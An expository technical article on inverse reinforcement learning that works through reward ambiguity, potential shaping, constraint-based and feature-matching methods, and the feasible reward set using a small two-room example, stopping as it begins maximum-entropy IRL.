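# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and guided cost learning compared with constraint-based reward recovery

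## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, usually recordings of a person or another agent (the demonstrator). In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward, a number for each thing an agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL instead looks for a reward that would account for the demonstrator's behaviour. Some papers call the problem inverse optimal control.

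Writing a reward by hand is difficult. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that takes it further away. The car would then learn to match speeds, but nothing in the reward would keep it from squeezing in just ahead of another car, so the designer would have to tune the reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that an optimiser can exploit a badly written reward in ways nobody intended, and that showing a robot the task is often easier and safer than specifying it.

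Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it and ran into a difficulty that most later work has had to deal with, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Showing how severe this reward ambiguity is requires some formalism.

### Markov decision processes

Almost all work on IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \mu_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$, called the dynamics, is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the first state. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about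 35% of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

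The Q-function gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first, even if $a$ differs from the action given by $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Its value function $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

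which reads: the best total from here is the best available sum of a reward now and the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. The expression in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$. Whoever knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking, in each state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. Two actions may tie, so an MDP can have many optimal policies, although they all share one $V^*$ and one $Q^*$.

The last object is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

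$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one, so $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its discounted time that the agent spends doing $a$ in $s$. It earns its place through a simple identity:

$$(1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big] = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

When behaviour is represented by its occupancy measure, behaviour and reward are two lists of numbers of the same length, and the total reward is their dot product, up to a constant. The total is therefore linear in the reward, which is useful when the reward is the unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to measure how far a demonstrator falls short under a candidate reward. It finds the largest dot product that any policy's occupancy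 measure reaches with that reward, then subtracts the demonstrator's. The difference is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for that reward.

### What people want the reward for

IRL is the problem of inferring an MDP's reward $r$ from the rest of the MDP and either a policy or a set of recorded trajectories. How good the inferred reward has to be depends on its purpose.

The most modest purpose of inferring a reward is to predict or imitate behaviour. Arora and Doshi list systems that predict taxi routes and pedestrian movements. They also describe the project that first brought IRL wide attention, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Such imitation does not require the correct reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning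 via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm's policy performs close to the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions without using any reward.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir, who put IRL in Bayesian form in 2007, gave the example of preference elicitation, in which the investigator wants to learn what someone values. If the question concerns choices like the recorded ones, a reward that ranks those choices correctly is enough.

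The most ambitious purpose is transfer, using a recovered reward where the dynamics differ from those in which the demonstrator acted. A company might collect demonstrations in a simulator and deploy in the real world, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that using the demonstrator's policy directly in the new setting can fail. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in transition noise may make the old policy useless while the goal stays the same. This is convincing for the demonstrator's true reward, but a reward recovered from demonstrations is one of many that fit them, and it may transfer much worse.

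### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly and knows it to be optimal. The reward is still wide open.

A constant reward, including zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. For example, if every action in every state gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has value 10 in every state, so any behaviour by the demonstrator is optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal, since it multiplies every value by that number.

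Potential shaping is less obvious. It arose in ordinary reinforcement learning, where engineers add bonus rewards to speed up training and sometimes regret it. In slides on the subject, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, a "potential", and replace the reward by

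$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The reward now also depends on the next state. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. With a discount below one and a bounded potential, the first term vanishes as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the agent cannot increase that shift by going in circles. Shaping turns $Q^*(s,a)$ into $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally and preserves their order. Adding one constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

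Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the careful version: among bonuses attached to transitions, the potential form is necessary (rescaling aside) if the optimal policies must survive without any assumption about the transitions or the reward. An IRL observer usually does know the transitions, and in one known environment many more rewards fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described all of them. For rewards on state-action pairs their condition reads: $r'$ has the same optimal policies as $r$ exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

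$$r'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \Psi(s') \;\le\; \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $r$ and for no others. Here $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The inequality is slack for every action that a perfect demonstrator avoids, so the observer can make those actions as unattractive as he likes. Was the avoided action slightly worse or catastrophic? Optimal behaviour gives no hint.

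For the same reason, it makes little sense to grade a recovered reward by comparing it with the true one number by number. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing values instead, by deriving a policy from the recovered reward and measuring how much less true reward it earns than the demonstrator's policy. By that standard, all the rewards that Skalse and colleagues describe are equally good in the environment of the demonstrations.

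### What changes when the environment changes

A lift with two buttons shows how inferring a reward from behaviour can fail. In the lobby, the left button takes a passenger to a garden and the right one to a basement, and the trip ends there. The passenger gets a reward of 1 in the garden and 0 everywhere else, so he presses left. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and we shape this reward with a potential of 10 on the garden and 0 elsewhere, written as a reward on state-action pairs, pressing left gives $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and being in the garden gives $1 - 10 = -9$. The discounted total is still $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$ for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from any demonstration with this lift.

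Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that the right button leads to the garden and the left to the basement. The passenger would press right. An agent trained on the shaped reward gets 9 for pressing left, which is no longer cancelled by reaching the garden, and $-8.1$ for pressing right, so it presses left and goes to the basement. The shaped reward rewards pressing the left button, which was equivalent to rewarding the garden only under the original wiring.

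Attaching the bonus to the transition (9 for arriving in the garden, by whatever button) fixes this case, because potential shaping in that form leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. However, the right button never leads to the garden in the original lift, so the reward for that transition has no effect there and the learning algorithm can leave it at any value. After the rewiring, that value determines which button is optimal under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any choice of target reward for each state-action pair, some reward matches the true one in expectation under the old dynamics and equals the target in expectation under the new dynamics wherever the two dynamics differ. They note that this result needs rewards that can depend on the next state. A reward on states alone avoids both problems in the lift, if one is willing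 to assume that the passenger cares about places and not about buttons.

More varied demonstrations also help. Anyone who watches the passenger use both lifts will see that he follows the garden. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who is noisy in a specific way. They report earlier results showing that demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave some directions of the reward undetermined, however many there are, and that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can determine them. They add a method for choosing which dynamics to put the demonstrator in next, since demonstrations are usually the hardest part to obtain.

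### Two rooms, two levers

An even smaller example is enough to compare methods of recovering a reward. Two rooms, A and B, each have two levers. The "stay" lever leaves the agent where it is, and the "switch" lever moves it to the other room. Both levers always work. The reward depends only on the room the agent is in, so it consists of two numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The discount factor is 0.9.

Two demonstrators use these levers. The first heads for B, always pulling "switch" in A and "stay" in B. The second does the same with probability 0.9 at each step and pulls the wrong lever with probability 0.1. An observer sees the pulls and wants to infer $r_A$ and $r_B$.

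Most people would guess that both demonstrators prefer B, but how strongly is much less clear. The second may like B only a little, or may like it a great deal but sometimes pull the wrong lever by mistake. The lever pulls look the same in both cases.

### Two responses

One response to this ambiguity is to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. The constraint-based formulation does this with inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the demonstrator to be optimal, or nearly so. The rewards that satisfy them form the feasible reward set. The inequalities are linear in the reward, so linear programming can handle them. (Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a different subject, despite the similar name. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the rules a demonstrator obeys, usually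 with the reward already known.) Training an agent requires choosing one reward from the set, which always includes the constant reward. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the inequalities may well return the constant reward.

The other response is to assume a model of how the demonstrator errs and fit one reward to the data by likelihood. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that higher-reward behaviour is exponentially more likely, and guided cost learning (2016) extends it to neural networks and unknown dynamics. The user gets a single reward to train on, but it depends on the error model, and Skalse and colleagues remark that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly. Kim and colleagues worry more specifically that fitting by likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, even when the demonstrator does it badly.

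To infer a reward from the second demonstrator in the two rooms, the observer must choose between constraints and likelihood. Constraints require the observer to state in advance how far from optimal the demonstrator might be, a bound called declared suboptimality, while likelihood requires the observer to state what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

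## Recovering rewards by constraints

Ng and Russell derived the constraints for the simplest case, in which the MDP has finitely many states, the observer knows its dynamics, the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator follows a deterministic optimal policy. They found a condition that a reward satisfies if and only if it makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Much of the later constraint-based work consists of dropping one of these assumptions and checking which results still hold.

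### Ng and Russell's condition

Let $a_1$ be the demonstrator's action in each state. In the two rooms, for the demonstrator who always heads for B, $a_1$ means "switch" in A and "stay" in B, and $a_2$ means the other lever. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and let $r$ be the unknown reward, a vector with one number per state.

The demonstrator's value function satisfies $V = r + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, since each state yields its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads. Collecting the $V$ terms on one side gives

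$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} r.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma < 1$. Its $(s, s')$ entry is the discounted number of visits the demonstrator makes to $s'$ starting from $s$, so $V$ is linear in $r$.

A policy is optimal exactly when no one-step deviation improves on it. The reward for the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the next state matters, and the requirement is $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ in every state and for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition:

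$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

That is one linear inequality for each state and each action the demonstrator avoided. In the two rooms, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the matrices are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad (I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

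So $V(A) = r_A + 9 r_B$ and $V(B) = 10 r_B$. Both inequalities reduce to $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to $r_B \ge r_A$. The observer learns that the demonstrator does not prefer A, but not how strongly he prefers B, or whether he prefers it at all.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Requiring the demonstrator's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the useless zero reward but, as Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, still admits rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

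In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell instead proposed two heuristics. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards, which they regarded as simpler. Together these make a linear program:

$$\max_r \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[ (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} r \Big]_s \;-\; \lambda \lVert r \rVert_1$$

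subject to the condition above and to $|r(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. The L1 norm $\lVert r \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and penalising it tends to set most of them to exactly zero. Without the bound $R_{\max}$ the program could have no finite solution, since doubling a reward doubles the margin.

In the two rooms each state contributes $r_B - r_A$ to the sum, so the program maximises

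$$2(r_B - r_A) - \lambda\big(|r_A| + |r_B|\big).$$

Raising $r_B$ by one unit adds 2 to the objective and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, as does lowering $r_A$ below zero by one unit. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the program returns $r_B = R_{\max}$ and $r_A = -R_{\max}$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it returns zero for both rooms. If $\lambda$ is exactly 2, many rewards are equally optimal, including those between these extremes.

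This jump occurs in general. Ng and Russell called it a phase transition and suggested a penalty weight just below it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives a formula for the critical weight and finds it in practice by bisection. In the two-room example the critical weight is 2, so Ng and Russell's advice leads to a weight such as $\lambda = 1.99$, and the "simplest" informative reward is then the largest one the bound allows.

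With a third room, the penalty works as intended. Suppose rooms A, B and C each have three levers, one leading to each room, and the demonstrator always goes to B. The condition is now $r_B \ge r_A$ and $r_B \ge r_C$, and the objective is $3\big(r_B - \max(r_A, r_C)\big)$ minus the penalty. For $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 3, the solution is $R_{\max}$ in B and zero in the other two rooms, which is a sensible guess. But it implies that the demonstrator is indifferent between A and C, and no observation supports that. If the door to B jams, an agent trained on this reward can't predict which of the other two rooms the demonstrator would choose.

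Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. With the true optimal policy as input, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (random rewards would score about 0), and its optimal policy agreed with the true policy in 94% of states. The constraints make the true policy optimal for any reward the program can return, so the other 6% presumably come from ties or rounding. Solving took 1.65 seconds. The program is quick and reproducible on small problems, but its weak point is the objective, which is a matter of taste. The program returns the same reward for a demonstrator who barely prefers B as for one who would do anything to reach it.

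Ng and Russell gave two further versions. For large state spaces, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and checked the constraints at a sample of states. Because the features might not be able to express any reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, they allowed violations but penalized them at double weight. For recorded trajectories without a known policy, they compared the demonstrator with a growing list of other policies. Each round finds weights under which the demonstrator scores higher than every policy on the list, solves for the best policy under those weights, and adds that policy to the list. Later methods kept this loop. Slides from a Brown University (2024) course describe the original algorithm as not very practical, though an important first step.

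### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng turned that loop into an algorithm with a guarantee. They assumed that the true reward is $r(s) = w^* \cdot \varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ lists $k$ known features of the state and $w^*$ lists unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations are its discounted feature totals,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\Big],$$

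and its value is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a learner's feature expectations lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then the two policies' values differ by at most $\epsilon$ under any weights the assumption allows, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The learner never needs to know which weights are the true ones.

The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, works as follows.

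1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations $\bar\mu$.
2. Set the weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, the direction from the current point to the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$. Stop if the distance is below $\epsilon$.
3. Solve the MDP with reward $w \cdot \varphi$ and compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy.
4. Project $\mu_E$ onto the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new point, call the projection $\bar\mu$, and return to step 2.

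The other algorithm replaces step 2 with a quadratic program that finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms all earlier policies by the widest margin. On 128-by-128 grids, the two algorithms converged at similar rates.

In the two-room example, with one feature per room and a start in A, suppose the projection method begins with a policy that stays in A forever. This policy spends 10 discounted steps in A and none in B, so its feature expectations are $(10, 0)$. The demonstrator, who always heads for B, has $(1, 9)$. The weights become $(-9, 9)$, and the best policy for them goes to B, which also gives $(1, 9)$. The algorithm stops with a perfect policy. If the initial policy had been the demonstrator's own, the algorithm would have stopped at once with zero weights. It would still have matched the demonstrator's feature expectations, but it would have produced no information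 about the reward.

The guarantee also holds for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The one who pulls the wrong lever a tenth of the time has feature expectations $(1.9, 8.1)$. The first weights are $(-8.1, 8.1)$, and the best policy for them again goes to B. The demonstrator's point lies on the line between the two policies found so far, so the algorithm stops and mixes them. With probability 0.1 the learner stays in A for ever, and with probability 0.9 it goes to B and stays there. This mixture matches the demonstrator's total under every reward on rooms, but the learner behaves quite differently from him. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer might inspect the individual policies and choose one by hand, and here the obvious choice is the policy that goes straight to B.

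Abbeel and Ng proved that $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstration trajectories are enough for the method's guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With ten features ($k = 10$), a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of $\epsilon = 1$ (values can reach 10) and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 12,000 trajectories. This worst-case bound grows with the number of features but not the number of states, so the method can be used in state spaces too large to enumerate.

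### Margins that grow with the mistake

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted one set of feature weights that would make the learner behave like the demonstrator across many maps. Their application was route planning for outdoor robots, where engineers usually tuned by hand the costs that a planner assigns to features such as slopes and vegetation, although everyone could see which route was good.

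They kept Ng and Russell's idea of a margin but scaled it. A loss vector $l$ sets a charge for each state-action pair that departs from the demonstration, for example 1 for each map cell that the demonstrator did not visit. The demonstrated behaviour must then beat every alternative by at least the alternative's total charge, so a route that differs in one cell may come close to the demonstrated one, while a completely different route must look much worse. For demonstration $i$, with visit frequencies $d_i$ and feature matrix $F_i$, the constraint is

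$$w^\top F_i\, d_i + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_{d} \,\big(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top\big)\, d,$$

where $d$ ranges over the visit frequencies of all policies. The program minimises $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus a price for the slack variables $\zeta_i$, which let a demonstration violate its constraint.

Zero weights now require slack because they leave every margin unmet. In the two-room example, suppose the margin is 1 for each pull of the lever that the demonstrator usually avoids. Each such pull puts the agent in A instead of B at the next step, which lowers the return by $0.9\,(r_B - r_A)$. If the demonstrator never errs, the constraint holds without slack when this reduction is at least 1. The smallest such reward is $-5/9$ in A and $5/9$ in B. The observer's choice of margin sets this scale, so the size of the recovered preference still gives no information about the demonstrator.

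The maximum on the right-hand side is itself a planning problem. Linear-programming duality replaces it with a minimum over value functions, which turns the whole task into one quadratic program whose constraints grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. Ratliff and his co-authors instead recommended moving the constraints into the objective and using a subgradient method, a form of gradient descent for functions with kinks. Each step solves every map with the current weights plus the loss, compares the planner's visit frequencies with the demonstrator's, and shifts the weights towards the features that the demonstrator meets more often than the planner does. The method works with any fast planner, and they used the path-finding algorithm A*.

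In one experiment, they trained the method on a single region of a map with two sets of example routes, one that kept to the road and one that suggested a wish to stay out of sight. On a separate region, the two learned cost maps produced correspondingly different routes. This shows that the method can generalise to new terrain when the features describe that terrain well, but it does not establish whether the learned weights are the demonstrator's.

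### Leaving the reward out altogether

If the goal is only to perform as well as the demonstrator, the loop of guessing a reward and solving for a policy is unnecessary. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of $k$ known "basis" rewards $R^1, \dots, R^k$, with unknown non-negative weights. In the worst case all the weight falls on whichever basis reward makes the learner look worst against the demonstrator. They therefore searched for a policy that maximises its smallest advantage over all the basis rewards. With $x$ for the (unnormalised) occupancy measure and $\hat V^i_E$ for the demonstrator's estimated total under $R^i$, the program is

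$$\max_{B,\,x} \; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} R^i(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \hat V^i_E \;\text{ for all } i,$$

together with the Bellman flow constraints, which require that $x \ge 0$ and that the discounted visits out of each state equal the discounted visits into it:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s'.$$

Every $x$ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers that policy. A standard solver can solve the problem in one call. In their experiments, this method ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire that solves an MDP in every iteration.

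The optimal $B$ is never negative, apart from estimation error, because the learner can always copy the demonstrator. When it is positive, the learner is better than the demonstrator under every reward the assumption permits. Whether it is positive can depend on the observer's prior knowledge of the reward. With one basis reward for being in A and one for being in B, no policy improves on the noisy demonstrator under both, since more time in B means less time in A, and the program reproduces his split of 1.9 in A and 8.1 in B. If the observer knows that the reward is 1 in B and between 0 and 0.5 in A, the basis rewards are $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Going straight to B then gains 0.9 under the first and 0.45 under the second, and the program returns that policy.

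The output is a policy without a reward, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the demonstrator values or who wants to train in a changed environment. But through linear programming duality, the flow constraints also describe the set of rewards consistent with a demonstration.

### The feasible reward set by duality

Take any reward $r(s,a)$ and any function $v$ of the state that satisfies the Bellman inequalities,

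$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Multiply each inequality by the occupancy $d(s,a)$ of some policy and add them up. The flow constraints make the terms in $v$ collapse, and the result is

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;\le\; (1-\gamma) \sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s).$$

So every such $v$ gives a ceiling on what any policy can earn under $r$. Minimising the ceiling over $v$ is a linear program, and maximising the earnings over $d$ is its dual. Strong duality, the standard theorem on such pairs, guarantees that the lowest ceiling equals the highest earnings. A demonstrator with occupancy measure $d_e$ is therefore optimal exactly when some ceiling touches his own earnings. Kim and colleagues use this to write the feasible reward set as all rewards $r$ for which there is a $v$ satisfying the Bellman inequalities and the zero duality gap,

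$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) - \sum_{s,a} d_e(s,a)\, r(s,a) = 0.$$

The function $v$ serves as a certificate of optimality. Both $r$ and $v$ are unknown, and everything is linear in the two together.

For the demonstrator who starts in A, switches to B and stays there, the certificate is the value function computed earlier, $v(A) = r_A + 9r_B$ and $v(B) = 10 r_B$. It gives an upper bound of $0.1\,(r_A + 9 r_B)$ on the normalized return. His occupancy measure puts 0.1 on "switch" in A and 0.9 on "stay" in B, so his normalized return is $0.1 r_A + 0.9 r_B$, which equals the bound. The Bellman inequalities for the two actions he doesn't take both reduce to $r_B \ge r_A$.

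In this case the dual form reproduces Ng and Russell's condition, but it also handles rewards on state-action pairs and demonstrators who randomise, and it needs no matrix inverse. Ng and Russell's condition requires the demonstrator to act optimally in every state, whereas a zero gap requires only that he earn the most possible from the initial distribution, so what he would do in states he never reaches does not matter. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves a corresponding characterisation for continuous states and actions, where $v$ is a function on a continuum and there are infinitely many inequalities.

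The geometry is worth picturing. The flow constraints and $d \ge 0$ cut out a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and each point of it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Its corners belong to deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the policies that are optimal for it are the points of the polytope that lie farthest in that direction. Recovering a reward means standing at the demonstrator's point and asking in which directions nothing lies farther. Those directions form the normal cone at that point:

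$$N(d_e) = \big\{\, r : r \cdot (d_e - d) \ge 0 \text{ for every } d \text{ in the polytope} \,\big\}.$$

The normal cone is wide at a sharp corner and thinner along an edge, and in the interior it contains only the directions in which the polytope is flat. Kim and colleagues intersect the cone with the set of non-negative rewards that sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but not the constant reward, which lies in the normal cone of every point.

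### What a little noise does

For state-only rewards, the polytope of the two rooms shrinks to a line segment. An agent that starts in A can spend between 0 and 90% of its discounted time in B, and the rest in A. The demonstrator who never errs is at the 90% end of the segment, where the normal cone is the half-plane $r_B \ge r_A$. The noisy demonstrator spends 81% of his discounted time in B, which puts him inside the segment. The normal cone there contains only the directions perpendicular to the segment, so $r_A = r_B$.

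A policy that sometimes pulls each lever is optimal only if both levers are equally good, so $V(A) = V(B)$ and hence $r_A = r_B$. Exact constraints therefore imply that the demonstrator is indifferent between A and B, even though he pulls the lever towards B nine times in ten.

Rewards on state-action pairs do no better. If a demonstrator visits every state and gives every action some probability, the zero gap forces every Bellman inequality to hold with equality, and the reward must be

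$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for some $v$. This is the zero reward after potential shaping (with $-v$ as the potential), so every policy is optimal for it. On a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, an error-free demonstrator leaves a feasible set of full dimension, 1,280. A demonstrator who occasionally takes each wrong action leaves a set of dimension 256, and every reward in it is useless.

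An error rate of one in a million has the same effect as choosing at random, because the constraints depend only on whether the demonstrator ever takes an action. The noise also doesn't have to occur in every state. If the demonstrator never errs in B but occasionally errs in A, the constraints still require the two levers in A to be equally good, which forces $r_A = r_B$.

Real demonstrators also look inconsistent for reasons other than clumsiness. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who pursues a series of subgoals and so acts differently in the same place at different times, and they warn that the program is then likely to return zero. They propose cutting the recording into segments, one per subgoal, and fitting a reward to each. They test this on a 48-by-48 grid where an agent chases a target that reappears elsewhere once caught, but they supply the cutting points, which an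 observer would normally have to estimate.

A cruder remedy is to replace the noisy policy with its most frequent action in each state. This works in the two-room example, where the most frequent action is to head for B. It works less well in a state that the demonstrator visited only once and where he took the wrong action by accident, because the observer then looks for a reward that makes that action optimal.

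Maximum margin planning handles the noisy demonstrator better than the exact constraints do because it has slack. With the same loss of 1 for the lever he usually avoids, the program returns the same reward as before, $-5/9$ and $5/9$, unless the penalty on slack is very low. Abbeel and Ng's method can handle him because it does not require the demonstrator to be optimal. The feasible-set approach can also allow slack, through a declared level of suboptimality, whereas maximum-entropy IRL models mistakes from the start. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell named suboptimal demonstrators as an important problem for later research.

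### Dynamics and repeated planning

All of these programs require a model of where each action leads, including the actions the demonstrator avoids. Ng and Russell's condition contains $P_a$ for every $a$, but recordings of a competent driver don't show what happens when the car leaves the road. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, drop the assumption of known dynamics and build the linear program from counts in the recordings. State-action pairs that never appear in the recordings get zero reward. They relax the zero-gap equation, partly because errors in the counts could otherwise exclude the true reward. To avoid a useless reward, they pick the one in the estimated set that most favours the demonstrator over a poor policy, such as choosing actions at random. This is Ng and Russell's margin,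 measured against a single chosen policy.

Planning also makes these methods computationally demanding. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves an MDP in every iteration, and maximum margin planning solves one for every training map at every step. A single linear program avoids this repetition but has to represent the entire MDP at once. Syed and colleagues put the worst-case running time of a typical solver at about the 3.5th power of the problem size, so doubling the number of states could multiply the time by about eleven, although solvers are usually much faster in practice. In *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich judged that solving their own quadratic program directly would be intractable in practice, for much the same reasons that the linear program of an ordinary MDP is hard to solve. A robot arm with seven joints that can each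 take any angle has infinitely many states, so they cannot all be listed in such a program.

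## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Exact constraints fail with the noisy demonstrator because they don't allow for mistakes. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can handle a noisy demonstrator, but many different behaviours produce the same feature totals, and the method has no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) give an example in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, then driving in circles on that trip until the mileage is right.

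*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposes choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the demonstrator's feature totals. Entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero if one trajectory is certain and largest if all trajectories are equally likely. The rule goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that any distribution with less entropy than the data allow adds a preference that the data do not support.

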